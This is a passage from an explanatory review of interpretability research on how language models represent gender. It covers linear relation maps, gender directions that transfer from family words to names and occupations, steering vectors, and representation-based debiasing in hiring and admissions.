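The researchers tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They counted a linear map as faithful for a subject if it gave the same first token as the full model. For 48% of the relations, the map was faithful for most subjects. But for companies and their chief executives, it matched the model at most 6% of the time, even though GPT-J got many of the answers right. A model can therefore answer questions about a relation correctly without representing it in this linear way.

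The gender relations were among the more linear. Running the map backwards produces a change to the subject's hidden state that is meant to make the model give a different, chosen answer. In the table, "causality" is the share of cases in which the model gave that answer.

| Relation | Layer where the map starts | Faithfulness | Causality | Examples in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a name | Token embeddings | 0.80 | 0.94 | 19 |
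| Gender of an occupation | 4 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 19 |
| Gender of a characteristic | 1 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 30 |

These figures come from very few words. Hernandez and colleagues used eight examples to build the map, which left 11 names or occupations to test, and they excluded any that GPT-J got wrong. They repeated the test 24 times with different examples, but always from the same short lists.

For a relation with only two answers, this large map reduces to a single direction. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the log-odds of "woman" over "man" after the map are

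(γ(woman) - γ(man)) · (βWs + b) = v · s + constant

where v = βWᵀ(γ(woman) - γ(man)). The map therefore decides between the two answers in the same way as a linear classifier, with a direction v and a dividing line set by the constant. High faithfulness means that one direction works for most names, or for most occupations. It doesn't mean that names and occupations have the same direction.

Hernandez and colleagues also tried adding one fixed vector to every subject, as in the classic analogy. This was less faithful than the full map. For gender, this is because a single offset can't move "James" and "Robert" to the same point labelled "man" unless they started at the same point. The full map can bring them together by discarding most of what distinguishes them.

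### Frequency and default answers

Whether a relation has a good linear map may depend partly on how often its subjects and answers, such as "France" and "Paris", occur together in training text. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted these co-occurrences for the OLMo models. Across factual relations, the counts had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject occurred and 0.59 for how often the answer did.

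Causality was consistently above 0.9 once a relation's word pairs had appeared together in the training data an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. Versions of the OLMo models saved during training showed that it didn't matter how early a relation reached the threshold.

Merullo and colleagues left gender out of their study. They explain that a model may associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to the word "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris". A text can show that a pilot is male by using "he" and "his" without using the word "man", so counting how often "pilot" and "man" appear together would miss much of the evidence. Their frequency thresholds therefore can't predict which gender associations will be linear. The correlation between frequency and linearity also doesn't prove that frequency causes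 linearity, because models recall common facts more accurately too.

They preferred causality to faithfulness because a map can score high on faithfulness by repeating an answer the model gives very often. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) gives a similar warning after testing 28 relations in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The problem is especially serious for gender. If a model answers "man" for 80% of occupations, a map that always gives "man" has a faithfulness of 0.8 without representing gender at all.

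### From occupations to names

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested whether maps transfer between relations by building a map for each relation in GPT-J and applying it to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the gender of occupations, characteristics and university degrees were interchangeable, each reaching an accuracy of around 0.65 on all three sets of words. The occupation map was slightly more accurate on characteristics than the map built for them.

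Christ and colleagues conclude that such maps extract a general property, such as gender or country, instead of a specific relation. The gender figures alone support this only modestly. With 19 to 38 examples per relation, an accuracy of 0.65 has a standard error of 8 to 11 percentage points, and always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time. The score is also lower than the 0.98 that Hernandez and colleagues reported earlier for occupations, partly because they compared the map's output with the model's own prediction, while Christ and colleagues compared it with the answer in the dataset.

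Christ and colleagues then added relations for the gender of authors, scientists, athletes, actors and fictional characters. They expected all the gender relations to form one group, but found two. Maps for occupations, characteristics and degrees formed one group, which they call "role", and maps for the people and characters formed the other, which they call "name". The answers were "woman" and "man" for every gender relation, so different answer words are unlikely to explain the split.

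This is evidence against one gender map for all kinds of words, but it doesn't prove that the two groups have different gender directions. A map can fail because it gives the wrong gender or because its top answer is some other word, and the accuracy score counts both as errors. The groups could also share a direction but need different dividing lines, like "monk" and "nun" in the earlier example. To separate these explanations, one could compare the direction v for the two groups and move the dividing line to the middle of the new group before scoring it.

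The split between roles and names fits the difference between definitional and stereotypical gender. A model can learn a particular author's gender as a fact, while the expected answer for "nurse" is a stereotype. Christ and colleagues found similar blocks of related maps in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, but they describe this split only for GPT-J, a model from 2021. They leave open whether their results extend to larger models or to models trained to follow instructions.

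## Does a gender direction hold across names, occupations and contexts in language models?

A gender direction carries over to new kinds of words and sentences well enough to measure gender, but it is less reliable for changing a model's behavior. In several language models, a direction built from words such as "she" and "daughter" also separates first names by gender, and a name's representation shifts along that direction when the text gives the person a gender-stereotyped job. But the neutral point along the direction can differ between tasks, and adding such a direction to a model's hidden states can change traits other than gender.

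### From family words to first names

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, built a gender direction in four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used the ten word pairs from Bolukbasi and colleagues except "Mary" and "John", the only pair of first names. For each word, they took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences containing it and made a copy of each with the other word of the pair in its place, so both words appeared in the same 6,000 contexts. They then averaged each word's hidden states over these contexts and computed the principal components of the pairs.

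The first component explained 32% to 42% of the variance, depending on the model, while random pairs had no dominant component. If the nine differences are equally long and equally aligned, these shares correspond to cosines of about 0.24 to 0.35 between them, compared with an average of 0.5 for the ten pairs in Google News. Using identical contexts rules out differences in context as a cause of divergence, but it also produces odd sentences in which a woman's name is followed by "he".

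An and colleagues then tested the direction on 470 first names, which ranged from almost always male to almost always female in US Social Security records. They put every name into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged its hidden states. They then trained classifiers on 70% of the names to predict whether most people with a given name are female. One classifier used the whole averaged vector, and others used only its dot product with one direction. The table shows their accuracy on the remaining names.

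| Model | Whole vector | First component | Second component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 50.8% | 47.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.0% | 67.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| OLMo-7B | 76.6% | 80.6% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7% | 70.6% | 49.1% | 55.6% |

The direction came from pronouns, family words and general words for people, yet it also sorted names, which makes this measurement transfer. The classifier had only 329 names to learn from, far fewer than the numbers in each vector, so with the whole vector it could easily fit accidental features of those names. The direction therefore may not hold all the gender information, even though a name's position along it can be a better predictor than the whole vector.

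The evidence from Mistral is weaker. An and colleagues suggest that its first two principal components together capture gender better than the first alone, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 51.8% when they averaged the two. That test isn't conclusive, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and reversing one would change the average. Giving the classifier both values separately would be a fairer test.

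Christ and colleagues may have found a split between roles and names because the two groups share a direction but need different dividing lines. An and colleagues' classifier learned a new dividing line from the names themselves, and the direction worked. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two studies used different models and words.

The direction captures degrees of gender too. In all four models, a name's position along it correlated strongly with the share of people with that name who are female. The position also correlated with the probability that the model answered "female" when asked about the name.

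### How an occupation moves a name

An and colleagues tested how context affects a name's representation by using a prompt that states a person's occupation and then asks for their gender, such as "Dakota is a nurse. Is Dakota male or female?" The model processes text from left to right, so only the hidden state for the second "Dakota" can reflect the occupation. The researchers measured how far the name's hidden state moved along the gender direction between the two mentions. They repeated this for 28 occupations and for the neutral word "person".

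In all four models, occupations moved names towards the gender of most of their workers. The probability of the answer "female" rose with mostly female occupations and fell with mostly male ones. Ambiguous names moved more than strongly gendered ones. In every model except OLMo-7B, strongly gendered names largely kept their original gender in the answers.

The researchers computed a gender direction from words such as "she" and "mother", and found that a stereotype about nurses changed a name's position along it. This is some of the best evidence that definitional and stereotypical gender share a direction inside language models. Static embeddings couldn't show this effect, because in them "nurse" has its own gender score but can't change another word's.

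But the word "nurse" may have moved the name just by being nearby, whether or not the text said Dakota was a nurse. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in models' answers in *Guilt by Association*. They asked nine models for a person's likely gender, using prompts about 124 gendered concepts, including shops, sports, occupations and academic fields. They compared prompts in which the person uses a gendered place or object, such as "Someone shopped at a flower shop", with prompts in which it is only present, such as "Someone walked past a flower shop".

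Describing a person as walking past a place or object associated with women raised the share of "female" answers to 34.8%, from 14.2% with a neutral prompt. Across all concepts, walking past produced a shift towards the stereotype 73% as large as when the person used the place or object. In the four models whose next-token probabilities the researchers examined, mere presence raised the log-odds of the stereotyped pronoun by 0.66 on average, compared with 0.81 for direct involvement. If these are natural logarithms, the odds rose by factors of about 1.9 and 2.2.

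Chen and colleagues connect this to semantic leakage, a wider tendency for an irrelevant word in a prompt to influence the answer. For example, when a prompt includes the fact that Henry likes koalas, a model tends to name a favourite food for Michael that is closer in meaning to koalas than it otherwise would. Four of the nine models showed more leakage when the two sentences were about different people than when they were about the same person.

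The leakage experiments measured outputs, so they don't show whether "flower shop" and "nurse" affect the same direction. A shared gender direction could explain why so many unrelated concepts shift the pronoun, but so could separate associations between each concept and "she". Repeating An and colleagues' measurement with sentences such as "Dakota walked past a nurse" would test whether mentioning a nurse is enough to shift the name. If the name moved almost as far as before, the original shift would be weak evidence that the model had assigned a gendered role to Dakota.

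### From a name's position to biased predictions

An and colleagues also checked whether a name's position along the direction could reveal bias in a practical task. They removed the names and pronouns from short biographies, inserted each of the 470 names in turn, and asked models to identify the person's occupation. The biographies covered 28 occupations, with 135 women and 135 men for each. Since the rest of the biography stayed the same, any change in the answer came from the name.

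The name in a biography often affected which occupation the model identified. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B identified an author of Christian sports books as a pastor when the name was Luis or Logan, but as a journalist when it was Alejandra or Margarete. The correlation between how female a name is and how often the model answered correctly was -0.55 across all the biographies of pastors and 0.68 across those of dietitians.

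The researchers then computed a second correlation for each occupation, between a name's position along the gender direction and the probability of the correct answer. The two correlations broadly agreed across the 28 occupations, with a Spearman correlation of 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for Mistral-7B. But the internal measure alone would miss biased behaviour for "nurse" and "journalist" and indicate bias for "physician" and "accountant" without matching bias in the answers.

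Mistral's two correlations matched more closely even though its direction sorted names less accurately, so accuracy at sorting names doesn't predict how useful a direction is for finding bias. The match also doesn't prove that the models use the direction. Female names lie further along it, so a name's position would correlate with the predictions even if the models relied on other information in the name. Testing whether the models use the direction requires changing their hidden states.

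### A direction from the model's own answers

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, made such changes using a direction computed without word pairs or human labels. They gave eight models sentences about people and asked which gender each sentence indicated. For each prompt, they computed a disparity score by subtracting the total probability of male answers from that of female answers. They classed prompts as female if the score was above 0.05, male if it was below -0.05, and neutral otherwise.

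The vector for the female group is a weighted average of its hidden states, measured from the average neutral state h₀:

v_F = Σ s(x) (h(x) - h₀) / Σ s(x)

A sentence with a score of 0.9 therefore counts three times as much as one with a score of 0.3. The researchers computed a vector for the male group in the same way, scaled both to length 1, and subtracted the male vector from the female one. They did this at every layer and chose the one where the resulting vector best separated female from male answers on new prompts.

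On sentences of the same kind, positions along the chosen direction correlated with the disparity scores at 0.85 to 0.98, compared with 0.69 to 0.96 for the difference between the two groups' averages. The best layers were close to the output, where the hidden state already reflects the coming answer. The direction could therefore partly represent the choice between answering "female" and "male", which is narrower than gender in general.

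To change a model's behaviour, Cyberey and colleagues multiplied each hidden state's component along the gender direction by λ and added the result to that hidden state. A λ of -1 removes the component, and -2 reverses it. Removing it reduced the typical size of the disparity score from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B.

The same direction was also tested on a task in which a model fills in a missing pronoun, in sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. In Qwen-1.8B, the sentences' positions along the direction still had a correlation of 0.82 with the model's pronoun bias. But nearly all the sentences lay on the female side of zero, including those for which the model favoured "he". Removing the component along this direction therefore corrected the male-leaning sentences too little, and setting λ to -1.5 didn't solve the problem.

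The researchers moved the zero point by subtracting the average hidden state of a third of the pronoun sentences before measuring the component. Most of the bias scores then moved closer to zero. With a λ of -2, the scores were about the same size as the originals but had opposite signs. This is good evidence of intervention transfer, because reversing the component also reversed the model's preference. The need to move the zero point resembles the earlier case of "monk" and "nun", where the direction was right but the dividing line was in the wrong place.

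The second new task asked the same model what a person with a given name does in an industry such as technology or healthcare. The prompts had no gendered words except the names, yet male names lay towards the male end of the direction, female names towards the female end, and neutral names closest to the middle. The gaps between male and female names were largest for "software engineer" and "product manager" in technology and for "nurse" and "doctor" in healthcare. Removing the component, again with an adjusted zero point, narrowed the gap for most of the job titles with the largest gaps. Answers such as "healthcare professional" became relatively more common for male names.

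### When does steering work reliably?

If parallel differences also make steering reliable, researchers could predict whether an intervention will transfer by measuring the angles between those differences. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 behaviours in the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The behaviours included personality traits, political attitudes and potentially dangerous tendencies, so the findings apply to gender only by analogy.

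In one study, researchers took two answers to each question, one that showed a behaviour and one that didn't, and subtracted the second answer's hidden state from the first's. They averaged 250 of these differences to get a steering vector. Steering worked on average, but it moved the model away from the intended answer in about a third of cases, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

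Steering had larger effects and moved fewer cases the wrong way for behaviours whose differences pointed in similar directions. Disagreement between the differences can cause failures. For example, if three questions have the differences (1, 2), (1, 2) and (1, -2), their average is about (1, 0.67). The dot product of this average with the third difference is -0.33, so adding the average moves the third question's hidden state away from the wanted answer, even though all three differences share the same first number.

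*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) confirms that agreement in direction predicts steering success, and attributes unreliability mainly to inconsistent directions and little to differences in length. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship between the size of the average difference and steering quality across 50 behaviours. Braun and colleagues did find that separation matters when measured relative to the spread within each group. This is a different quantity, since two group averages can be far apart while the groups still overlap heavily.

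For gender, this suggests that a vector from closely aligned pairs should steer more reliably than one from nearly perpendicular pairs. But more than one direction can steer successfully. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from the same questions using seven prompt formats. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the formats had similar success overall. Two research groups could therefore both steer gender successfully with vectors that point in very different directions.

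### Race and gender in hiring decisions

Hiring is a practical test of whether a direction transfers to new contexts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés under names that suggested different races and genders. In simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate kept bias low. When they added details such as a company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

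To reduce it, they computed race and gender directions from a separate collection of artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. At each layer, they took the difference between two groups' average hidden states, adjusted it for how much each number in the hidden state normally varies, and scaled it to length 1. They then moved every hidden state v to the midpoint b between the two groups along the resulting direction u:

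v′ = v - (v · u - b) u

The neutral point may not be at zero, which was the difficulty in the pronoun task, so the intervention sets the component to b instead. An early version of the intervention used zero and left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The directions transferred from the artificial scenarios to the real résumés. In four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the remaining bias was usually below 1% and always below 2.5%. The results for gender followed the same pattern as those for race, but the initial gaps were smaller. The intervention also reduced bias when the only clue was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from other signals of race and gender. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

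This is strong practical evidence, but it doesn't show that gender has one direction, because the researchers computed a new direction at each layer, edited every token, and changed race and gender together. The preference for women is worth comparing with An and colleagues' results. The résumés came from information technology, where a simple stereotype would favour men, so knowing that a model represents a candidate as female isn't enough to predict whether it will favour her.

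Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found much weaker transfer for race. They studied university admissions and hiring decisions in two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, using names to signal race. With a method called distributed alignment search, they looked for a race subspace in which replacing one applicant's component with another's would change the model's decision as if the name had changed. In Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of 2,048 dimensions, and these swaps produced the expected decision up to 85% of the time.

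They then took the subspace from admissions and, in three new settings, replaced each applicant's component in it with the average over all races. Their bias score is 0 when all four races get the same decisions and 50 when the model always accepts two races and rejects the other two. The numbers in brackets are the changes in overall acceptance rate, in percentage points.

| New setting for Gemma | Original bias | Race component averaged | Random subspace removed | Whole hidden state averaged |
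|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring decisions | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4) | 3.95 (+6) | 20.67 (-38) |
| Admissions profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 (-37) | 6.52 (+23) | 15.19 (-8) |
| Race stated in the profile | 22.32 | 4.83 (+21) | 23.03 (-5) | 5.05 (+16) |

Nguyen and Tan count hiring as a success and the other two as failures. With the bulleted list, the bias score fell only because Gemma rejected almost everyone. When the profile stated the applicant's race, averaging the race component did little better than averaging the whole hidden state. The success in hiring is modest, because removing a random subspace achieved most of the same reduction. In LLaMA, the intervention didn't meaningfully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

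The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Nguyen and Tan trained 500 dimensions to reproduce decisions at one layer and one token, and that many dimensions can easily fit details of a particular prompt. Karvonen and Marks used one difference between averages per layer, which is much less able to fit such details, and their models were larger. Applying both methods to the same models and prompts could show whether the representation of race itself changes with the format, or only the subspace that the search finds.

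### Why a consistent direction need not be a pure one

Even a direction that transfers perfectly can encode meanings other than gender. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied this in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* using 32 scales, including masculine to feminine, soft to hard and beautiful to ugly. They built an axis for each scale in Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters by averaging the differences between ten pairs of opposites. They then compared the positions of 360 words along each axis with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans.

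The positions correlated with people's ratings on every scale, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. When people's ratings on two scales were strongly correlated, the corresponding axes tended to have a high cosine similarity. Three principal components explained over 45% of the variance of the 32 axes in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if all the axes had been perpendicular.

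Kozlowski and Boutyline then steered individual words. For example, they moved "piano" towards "beautiful" and asked whether the model associated it more with "soft" or "hard". They changed only the hidden states of the word itself, at one layer, so the intervention couldn't directly force a particular answer. Moving a word along one axis shifted its associations on another roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports the same pattern for 28 axes in models' token embeddings.

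The geometry predicts this. If f and g are two axes of length 1, moving a hidden state w by a distance t along f changes its position along g by

(w + t f) · g - w · g = t cos(f, g)

If two axes have a cosine of 0.3, moving any word 10 units along the first also moves it 3 units along the second. The effects on other scales were much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so were the effects on the intended scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore attribute the difference to the larger model being harder to steer, not to its axes overlapping less.

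The differences between female words and their male counterparts could be exactly parallel and still mix gender with another concept, such as softness. Suppose G represents gender alone, S represents softness, and the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long. If every difference were G + 0.5S, all the differences would have a cosine of 1 with one another. But the gender direction would have a cosine of about 0.45 with softness, so steering towards "female" would also steer towards softness. Comparing the pairs can't reveal S, and averaging them can't remove it, because every difference contains the same amount of it.

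A researcher could subtract the component along S, but whether that improves the direction depends on its purpose. The overlap is part of the result in a study of how people associate femininity with softness, but it's an error if the goal is to change "he" to "she" in a story without altering the character's personality.

### The "gender bias" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to study Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and found a feature, or learned direction, that responds to "discussions of gender bias in professions". Lee and colleagues contrasted this result with turning "king" into "queen".

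The direction from "king" to "queen" runs from male to female, while the feature represents a topic. Sentences about discrimination against male nurses and against female engineers could both activate it strongly, whereas the words "king" and "queen" may not activate it at all. Strengthening the feature should therefore make the model more likely to discuss gender stereotypes, but would not necessarily change "she" to "he".

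In a sample answer from Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, a model steered at a strength of 5 continued a sentence about asking a nurse a question with "she answered politely". The model kept the stereotypical pronoun but began to discuss the stereotype, explaining that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field and that many nurses are men.

In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), raising the feature's strength from -5 to 5 increased a standard measure of gender bias by 10%. It also increased age bias by 13%, even though the feature doesn't particularly respond to text about age. Anthropic notes that its labels describe the text that activates a feature, which may not match the effect of strengthening it. The increase in age bias resembles the spillover between Kozlowski and Boutyline's axes, but Anthropic didn't test whether overlapping directions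 caused it.

Strengthening features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, which have no specific connection to gender, worked better. It tended to reduce bias scores in all nine categories that Anthropic measured. A lower gender bias score after steering therefore doesn't by itself show that the steering vector represents gender.

The number of features that a sparse autoencoder finds for a concept also depends on its size. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released by Anthropic in 2024) describes a "San Francisco" feature in an autoencoder with 1 million features that split into two in a version with 4 million and eleven in one with 34 million, all pointing in similar directions. A "gender bias" feature could split in the same way, so finding one doesn't show that the model has only one direction for the concept. Failing to find a feature is also weak evidence that the model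 doesn't represent the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them.
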